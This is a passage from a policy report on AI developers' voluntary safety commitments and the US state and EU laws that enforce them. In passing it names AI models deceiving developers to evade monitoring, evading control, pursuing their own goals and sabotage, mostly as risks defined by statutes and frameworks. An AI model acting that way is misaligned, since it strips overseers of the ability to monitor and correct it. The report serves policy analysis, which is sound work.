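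By contrast, every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. The score for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half of the companies got full credit because they made no models that produce either.

These scores have an important limit, which is that a company got zero if the researchers found no public evidence, even if it was keeping its promise in private. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Silence is especially hard to interpret on security, since a company might protect its model weights well and sensibly avoid describing how. It is less excusable for rewards to outsiders, which work only if people know about them.

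The scoring could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitments were worded so vaguely that the two researchers agreed on only 76% of their initial scores. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time.

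The two studies used different standards, so their scores (53% for what companies did and 18% for what they wrote) don't show that companies behave better than they write. Wang and colleagues set a minimum standard that a company could often meet with one published example, while Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks with the practice of mature industries. Neither study measured how companies would have behaved if they had promised nothing.

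### The pledge to pause

From 2023, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to stop if necessary. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for GovAI, that the commitment was always weaker than that. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended this to any case where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic put this exception in a footnote and, in Williams and Freund's view, failed to correct the public impression that the pledge was binding.

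Version 3.0 dropped the pledge in February 2026. Anthropic's main reason was that pausing while its competitors continued might make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic also gave more practical reasons. It had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act, but its test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company may also be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, had concluded that nobody could yet secure model weights against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from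 national security agencies. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The argument about competitors matches the race model by Han and colleagues, in which signatories to a safety agreement are careful only when their rivals sign too. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risks are under control and Anthropic can't yet match them. These situations seem unlikely to arise often, because the first is ruled out if any competitor is close behind, and the second if any competitor with such a model can't show that its risks are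 under control.

Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive after studying the policy closely. They thought dropping the pledge to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking it would have caused a public outcry and publishing a worrying report probably won't. They also feared that other companies would follow Anthropic's example without adding new transparency. They argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and the new Risk Reports also cover some models it uses only internally.

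The change to the threshold for AI research is harder to defend. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covers some of what the formal case would have covered. Even so, outsiders have little reason to rely on a company's next requirement when it has relaxed an earlier one just as it was about to apply.

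Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, confirms that the company may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. It also improves oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewer. The higher research threshold changed again. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic would not count the second condition as met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace of progress constant.

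### Legal duties in a separate document

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements such as California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach to the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic had similarly published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2025.

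The law seems to have broadened what companies' frameworks cover. Stelling and colleagues found that only Google DeepMind's framework covered all four risk areas they looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and AI that does AI research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines risk levels for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI probably included manipulation because of the EU's Code; the American state bills leave it out. The framework also covers how OpenAI responds to serious incidents and reports them to outsiders.

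Separating the two documents makes it easier to see which promises a company could withdraw at any time. It also lets the company put as little as possible in the document regulators will read most closely. If a state can fine a company for breaking its published framework, the company has a reason to write it cautiously and put more ambitious promises elsewhere. Its lawyers would probably advise this even if everyone at the company meant to keep both sets of promises.

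### A step towards law, or a promise until it costs too much

Defenders of voluntary commitments say they prepare the way for law. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. California, New York and the EU now require or expect developers to write such documents, and Williams and Freund agree that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for these rules. Some companies also ask for more regulation. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a national framework that builds on the state laws. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists principles for AI legislation and the voluntary steps that Anthropic, which he runs, has taken towards them.

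Amodei also describes a way that good practices can spread without a law. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, but it works only for practices that researchers notice and care about.

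Sceptics expect companies to drop their commitments once they become expensive. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear explanation, and that several measured their risks against those of competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi also objects to the strategy of leading by example. He argues that Anthropic has to stay near the front to be an example, which encourages its rivals to build powerful AI faster as well as more carefully. He thinks the extra care doesn't justify the extra speed, because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

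The commitments that became law were mostly easy to keep, such as publishing a framework. Pausing is the hardest promise in a safety framework to keep, and it is not among the duties common to all the texts that CSIS compared. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause before any law had replaced it, partly because regulation had not arrived. By contrast, the companies that made promises at the White House in 2023 intended them to end when regulation arrived.

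A voluntary commitment can therefore serve as a stopgap only if a law replaces it before it becomes costly to keep. This is difficult because legislatures move slowly. Governments could make it easier by legislating first on the promises that companies are most likely to abandon, but legislatures have mostly done the opposite, because those are also the promises that companies least want in law.

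A company without a pledge may still hold back. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 and delayed training its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delays costly, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors may sometimes punish caution less than companies fear, although one day's share price is thin evidence, and a year-long pause might have a very different effect.

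### What outsiders cannot see

Most of what the public knows about these companies' conduct comes from the companies themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they might have underestimated what it could do. The company judged that none of this made its models much less safe. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapses, but nobody outside the company could check whether the list was complete. A company that never reviews itself, or never publishes the results, appears to have a better record than one that does.

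The same problem affects Anthropic's newer safety goals. One was to find more jailbreaks with its own methods than all the participants in its public reward programme had found combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months before its target date. The goal was better than most of the promises of 2023 because it was specific and the company published it in advance. But Anthropic chose the goal, built the system, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

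Outsiders could learn more from Risk Reports, but Anthropic decides what to remove from the public version. An outside review is required only if a report both covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Until July 2026, most employees could read the full text. The company now promises to show it to at least 200 of them, because some of the information is too sensitive to share more widely. That is a reasonable precaution against theft, but it means fewer people know enough to object.

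About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The reviewers don't assess whether the results were safe. The auditors who certified chemical companies under Responsible Care did much the same, and researchers found no effect of certification on emissions or accidents. A review would be more useful if outsiders saw the evidence behind a decision to release a model and said whether they would have made the same decision. They would need access to the model and to the company's unpublished tests, and very few organisations outside the industry have the expertise to use them.

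## How US law makes company commitments enforceable

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment usually risks only bad publicity. California changed this for safety frameworks with S.B. 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the act, developers decide what their frameworks contain, but the largest developers break the law if they don't follow them. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the act, opens with findings that the major developers have made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not every developer reports consistently or in enough detail.

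A California Legislature analysis describes S.B. 53 as much narrower than the vetoed S.B. 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

### California's S.B. 53, duty by duty

The act covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

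These duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A series of smaller incidents would therefore fall outside the act, even if they added up to a large harm.

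The act requires a large developer to publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of models it uses internally. The act does not say where a threshold should be or how good a safeguard must be. A company could probably meet this duty with a framework that most experts would consider inadequate, as long as it covered all ten subjects.

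The developer must also "implement" and "comply with" its framework. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The act therefore covers systems that customers never see, which most product safety law does not.

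Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

**Incident reports.** A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The developer must report stolen model weights as unauthorised access only if the theft causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk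 of catastrophe.

**Whistleblowers.** Developers may not punish employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections apply only to employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

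**Penalties.** Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. They apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but S.B. 53 itself sets no fine for failing to do so. California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public prosecutors sue over almost any unlawful business practice, might fill part of this gap.

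The act doesn't give any official the power to approve a framework, inspect a developer or delay a release. It resembles enforced self-regulation, except that no public body ratifies the company's rules.

### One promise, from policy to breach

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion writes in its framework that it won't release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until two outside teams have tested the safeguards. In 2023 this would have been a voluntary commitment with little legal force, but under S.B. 53 the company has a legal duty to follow it from the day of adoption.

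A rival then announces a launch, and the developer releases its own model after only one team has finished testing the safeguards, which violates its framework. The developer must also describe the role of outside evaluators in its published summary for the new model. If it admits that only one team tested the safeguards, it gives the Attorney General the evidence for a case. If it claims to have followed the framework in full, it probably commits a second violation by making a false statement. An employee on the safety team who knows about the missing test can report it and has legal protection against dismissal.

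The maximum penalty for the two violations is $2 million, which this company earns in about 21 minutes. The Attorney General might count more violations, since the act does not define how to count them. Even so, the fine would probably be small compared with the revenue the company could lose by waiting a month for the second team. Most of the deterrence would have to come from the publicity of a lawsuit.

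The developer could also avoid the problem lawfully by changing "two outside teams" to "appropriate outside testing" a week before the release. It must publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. The developer could release the model before publishing the new wording, although the Attorney General could argue that the company must follow the published version until it replaces it. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. That would have been lawful on the same terms even if the pledge had been part of a framework under S.B. 53.

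The company could also have made a vaguer promise from the start, such as to "seek outside testing where practicable". The Attorney General would then have had a much harder case. The act's weak point is that a company can avoid most of the risk of a penalty by keeping its promises vague.

Moving a promise into a separate voluntary policy reduces the legal risk but does not remove it. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, whether in its legally required framework, a blog post or an interview. A company may break the law if it publicly claims to follow a voluntary policy that it has secretly abandoned. But changing its mind later does not by itself make the company's original promise a lie.

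S.B. 53 makes it riskier for a large developer to break a promise quietly. The developer must either follow its framework or publicly change it and explain why. If it does neither, it risks a lawsuit. Journalists, customers and legislators therefore have more information than they had in 2023, but the developer still decides how much to promise.

### Enforcement in the first year

In February 2026, weeks after S.B. 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI denied any violation, saying the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously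 for long periods.

The dispute shows how much enforcement depends on the wording of a company's framework. In contract law, courts often interpret an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it. S.B. 53 contains no such rule for frameworks, and its good-faith exception protects a company that makes a statement based on a reasonable but mistaken reading. The Midas Project also couldn't sue for a penalty based on its interpretation, because only the Attorney General can.

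Outsiders will find it hard to judge how actively California enforces the act. Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employees' reports are all exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must publish annual reports from January 2027, but only with anonymous, aggregated information. If the Attorney General investigated a developer and persuaded it to correct a problem without a lawsuit, the public might never find out. That would be a success under Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, but to outsiders it would look the same as no enforcement at all.

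### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended version is much closer to California's law. The act repeats California's finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also defines large developers by California's $500 million revenue threshold instead of by computing power. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law leaves out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections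 of earlier drafts.

New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, explains that the state also created an office in its Department of Financial Services with authority to make rules. The office could eventually matter more than the shorter deadline, because rules are quicker to write than statutes and an office that works on frontier AI all the time can learn from the reports it receives. Its influence will depend on how far its rulemaking power extends and whether it can hire people who understand the models.

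Illinois went further than California and New York on verification by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law on 6 July 2026 as part of S.B. 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Akerman had pointed out that neither California nor New York had a clear mechanism for checking whether developers follow their own frameworks.

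| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protections in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
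| Main state body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the text as it left the first chamber), sets out how the audits should work. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses its internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy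 of the report.

In the earlier example, a thorough auditor would discover that the second outside team had never finished. In California, this might come to light only if the company or an employee disclosed it. But an annual audit might not reveal the breach until many months after the release, when the company might have replaced the model. An audit also couldn't fix a weak framework. If the developer had lawfully changed its promise to one of "appropriate outside testing", the auditor could report full compliance.

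The auditor's independence is also limited. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the engrossed text doesn't require it to change auditors after a few years. Only a few companies will need these audits, so losing one client could seriously hurt an audit firm's business.

Redactions may be a bigger problem. The engrossed text lets state officials see the audit report on request, but "with redactions", so the company may be able to withhold the details that would help the state decide whether to sue. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public disclosure, which suggests that the drafters expected officials to get them in some cases, though the text doesn't specify how.

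Illinois also requires large developers to register, disclose their main owners and share the state's costs of running the scheme. A developer that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The registration fees could be one of the more useful provisions, because a state agency needs money to hire staff who can understand audit reports.

### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one. S.B. 813 creates a category of independent verification organisations, which are auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The enacted text (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for recognising these auditors and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety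 experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

Senator McNerney, the bill's author, welcomed it as a landmark law that would establish independent evaluations of AI. His office also calls the framework voluntary, and under the text no company has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system. The law also does not make a company liable merely for failing to meet a standard under it.

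Earlier versions of the bill would have given companies a stronger reason to take part. In the first version about AI, certification by a private body was an affirmative defence that could have defeated a claim for personal injury or property damage. A later version created a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so a court would have assumed that a certified developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. The final law makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

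The bill therefore moved away from Ball's proposal to protect certified developers from some lawsuits. Victims can still sue, but fewer companies may volunteer for an audit that could produce evidence against them. For now, the final version seems better for the public, because nobody knows yet whether AI audits are good enough to justify legal protection. If audits prove reliable, the legislature could later strengthen the incentive to undergo them.

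The companion law, A.B. 1405, regulates anyone who audits the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must create a public register by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or carry out these audits. Auditors may not check their own work or have interests that would impair their independence. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who had a significant role in its subject at the audited company during the previous 12 months. Auditors who break the rules can be removed from the register and referred to the Attorney General.

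An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer may therefore have a reason to be lenient, although a long ban could make it harder to recruit experts from such a small field.

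A.B. 1405 requires auditors to describe the limits of their work in their reports, including any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. This would make it harder for a developer to present a narrow audit as proof of safety. However, the law requires the auditor to give the report to the company, not to the public.

Illinois will require its first audits in 2028, a year before California's register opens. California's criteria for expert organisations may not be ready until the month the Illinois duty begins, so the first auditors will have to develop their methods largely without California's help. California might still end up providing some of the rules for the people who do the audits Illinois requires.

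### Older routes: consumers, investors and victims

A safety promise can also gain legal force through laws that were not written for AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC applied this standard to privacy policies in the late 1990s, so companies had to keep the privacy promises they made, even though few American companies were legally required to publish a policy.

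The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It typically obtains an order first and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook settled an FTC case over its privacy practices in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating the resulting order. The same approach could work against an AI developer that advertised safety tests it hadn't done.

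Section 5 of the FTC Act would work less well for promises about catastrophic misuse. A customer who buys a chatbot to draft letters may not care whether the developer tested it for help with biological weapons, so the FTC could struggle to show that a false claim about those tests affected anyone's choice. S.B. 53 avoids this problem because it bans false statements whether or not they mislead a consumer. Most states have consumer protection laws similar to Section 5, and some let individuals sue, but the victims of a disaster often won't be the people who bought the product.

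Securities law protects investors through Rule 10b-5, which prohibits a company from making a false or misleading statement about a material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of its securities. Investors who sue must show that the company acted intentionally or recklessly, that they relied on the statement, and that they lost money as a result. Courts usually dismiss claims based on general statements such as "safety is our priority", because reasonable investors don't rely on them. A false statement that two outside teams had tested a model would be specific enough to support a case.

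Penalties under securities law can be much larger than under S.B. 53. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, 200 times California's maximum for a single violation, to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after the plane's first crash. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its pause in November 2026, which is some evidence that investors consider safety decisions material. But investors lose money only when the share price falls, so securities law offers little protection if a risky release is profitable and the harm never comes to light. Enforcement also usually comes after the damage is done.

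Negligence law lets people sue a company whose failure to take reasonable care harmed them. Industry practice helps courts decide what reasonable care means, although it isn't decisive. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the American east coast. Their crews had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the tug owners liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

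Voluntary commitments can affect companies that never made them. If most leading developers test their models for dangerous abilities, a court may conclude that a developer that skipped these tests was careless. If the whole industry's standards are low, following them isn't a complete defence. S.B. 813 similarly treats an audit as relevant evidence but doesn't let it settle the case.

A company's own framework can be evidence too. Courts often let juries see a defendant's internal safety rules, but they usually don't treat a breach as automatic proof of negligence, partly because this would discourage companies from setting themselves high standards. S.B. 53 makes the position less clear because a victim might argue that a developer broke the statute by breaking its framework. In many states, a person who breaks a safety statute is presumed negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that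 kind of harm. The act says its duties add to those under other laws, but it does not expressly settle whether breaking a framework creates this presumption.

Causation is often the hardest part of a negligence case. If a terrorist used several chatbots, a library and a stolen laboratory sample, a victim would have to show that one developer's carelessness made a difference. Shavell's point about limited assets also applies, since even a successful lawsuit can't make a company pay more than it has. Negligence law is probably most useful for smaller, more frequent harms, where victims can trace the cause and the company can afford to compensate them.

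### The federal dispute

Congress has spent longer debating state AI laws than the details of a federal one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't override a valid state law by itself, so the administration needs either a court decision or an act of Congress.

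The White House has also pressured individual states. In February 2026 it told Utah legislators that it opposed H.B. 286, a Republican member's bill that would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans. The bill relied mainly on disclosure, which suggests that the administration objected to more than burdensome technical rules. Illinois later became the third state with a comprehensive frontier safety law, after California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

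The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which combines audits and emergency orders with preemption of state law. A redraft followed in November 2026, and Anthropic has proposed its own draft bill. Emergency orders would let the federal government stop a dangerous release, which California cannot do under S.B. 53. That law lets the state penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. Federal audits could also make the Illinois approach national. The main question is how much state law the Act would preempt.

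H.R. 9925 will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress convenes. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it, and new members and committee leaders could change its terms.

How far a federal law preempts state rules depends heavily on its wording. It can set a minimum and let states demand more, or set a maximum and forbid stricter state rules. Congress can also choose a compromise, as it did in the Clean Air Act, which lets California seek federal permission for stricter car emission standards that other states can then adopt. A federal AI law could similarly let states add requirements on a few subjects, such as audits, while keeping definitions and reporting deadlines uniform.

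Preemption can also remove victims' right to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocked many state lawsuits over medical devices that had gone through the government's full approval process. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a patient to sue a drug company over an inadequate warning even though the government had approved the label. The medical device statute had an express preemption clause, while the drug statute had none for this kind of claim. An AI bill that overrides state "requirements" could therefore block negligence lawsuits as well as statutes like S.B. 53, unless Congress clearly protects those lawsuits.

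The state laws already allow for federal action. S.B. 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California can let companies follow a federal incident reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own. Illinois offers the same option for its whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires equivalent independent audits. Companies could then avoid duplicate work without Congress overriding the states. However, each state would decide whether the federal rule was good enough, and supporters of preemption want to remove that discretion.

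### One national rule or several state laws

Supporters of a single national rule argue that AI models cross state borders as soon as they are released, so it makes little sense for a developer to answer to 50 legislatures. Levi and colleagues describe the existing laws as an emerging patchwork. Unlike the states, the federal government has classified intelligence, experts on nuclear and biological weapons, and authority over exports. It is also better placed to negotiate with other countries. If a model had to be shut down in an emergency, most people would want one authority to decide.

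The argument that a patchwork of state laws burdens companies is weaker for frontier safety than for some other areas of AI law. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws share a core template, and their revenue thresholds, definitions of a frontier model and basic duties are now very similar. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's deadline too. It may have to file several versions of the same document, but the cost is modest for a business with revenue above $500 million. The burden would grow if other states adopted conflicting definitions or technical tests.

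The main argument for state laws is that Congress has failed to act. California required companies to follow their frameworks while federal legislators were still debating whether states should act. States can also try different approaches. If the Illinois audits prove useful, other states can copy them, and if they produce only paperwork, Congress can avoid requiring them. Having several enforcers also provides some protection, because a company that persuades one attorney general not to act could still face enforcement by the others.

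This insurance is limited because all three states depend heavily on information from the same few developers, so they may miss the same problem. They also lack the federal government's access to intelligence, and a small state office may struggle to interpret an incident report. State laws therefore look more useful for enforcing disclosure than for deciding whether a model is safe.

Federal preemption would do the most damage if Congress removed the duty to follow a published framework and put nothing similar in its place. A company that broke its framework would then again mostly risk bad publicity, apart from any consumer, securities or negligence claims that survived. A federal law that kept this duty, added audits and allowed emergency orders would probably protect the public better than the three state laws do, even if it replaced them. A reasonable test for any federal bill is therefore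 whether it would let a developer do something that the strictest state currently forbids.

### From legal duties to safer models

Researchers can learn from a statute what a developer must do and what a court can order, but not whether the law makes the developer's models less dangerous. The penalties in S.B. 53 look too small to change a major release decision, but a company might still complete a test because its lawyers don't want to explain why it was skipped. Researchers can't find such effects in the statute's text, and companies have little reason to reveal how close they came to breaking the law.

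Comparing companies is also difficult because S.B. 53 covers all the large American frontier developers at once, whereas King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care. Smaller developers make a poor comparison group because there are few of them and their models are usually less capable. Researchers could instead use the criteria of Stelling and colleagues to compare frameworks from before and after January 2026 and see whether companies replaced firm promises with vague ones. Such a change would suggest that legal liability had discouraged ambitious commitments, although competition and changes in federal policy could have the same effect.

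The incident figures due from January 2027 will also be hard to interpret. A rise in reports could mean that models have become more dangerous, that more companies are obeying the law, or that developers have become better at noticing problems. The Illinois audits may provide better evidence from 2028, because auditors will have to describe material departures from the frameworks. If those descriptions are not redacted, researchers could compare them with what each developer had already disclosed and estimate how often companies break their commitments without disclosing it.

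## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

California's S.B. 53 mainly penalizes large developers for breaking their own commitments. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks, whether or not they have made any commitments. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to do this.

### What the Act requires

The Act regulates providers, the companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Under Article 53, the provider of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training.

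Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and tampering. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must then notify the Commission, but it can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk.

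This threshold may soon catch too many companies. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow these rules. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* with a statement in which these experts warn that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urge the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better measure. Doing so would answer much of the complaint that the rules are a burden, because the largest developers can easily afford the paperwork and a start-up with a mid-range model may not be able to. The Code also lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways.

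### Who wrote the Code

Hill (2025) reports in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code and that nearly 1,000 people took part. The experts write in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they collected comments on each draft through a survey, working groups and workshops for providers.

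The workshops gave companies their own channel for input. Companies also had leverage, because a voluntary code that no large provider signed would have been useless. Several had said they would not sign the second draft, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. But the Commission could impose common rules if the Code wasn't ready by August 2025 or wasn't good enough. The negotiation resembled Segerson and Miceli's model of a deal made under the threat of a law, except that the duty was already law and only the details were open.

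Critics can point to some signs of industry influence on the Code. During the negotiations, people disagreed about whether it should focus on extreme risks or give equal attention to others, such as harm to fundamental rights. The final text names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Fundamental rights barely figure in this list, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out, and including them would have made providers' costs harder to predict.

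However, companies did not get everything they wanted. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, objected to a draft that would have given outside evaluators ample time, engineering support, computing power and largely unrestricted access to models. It suggested alternatives such as rewards for people who report flaws. The final Code still requires outside evaluation unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or an early search finds no qualified evaluator.

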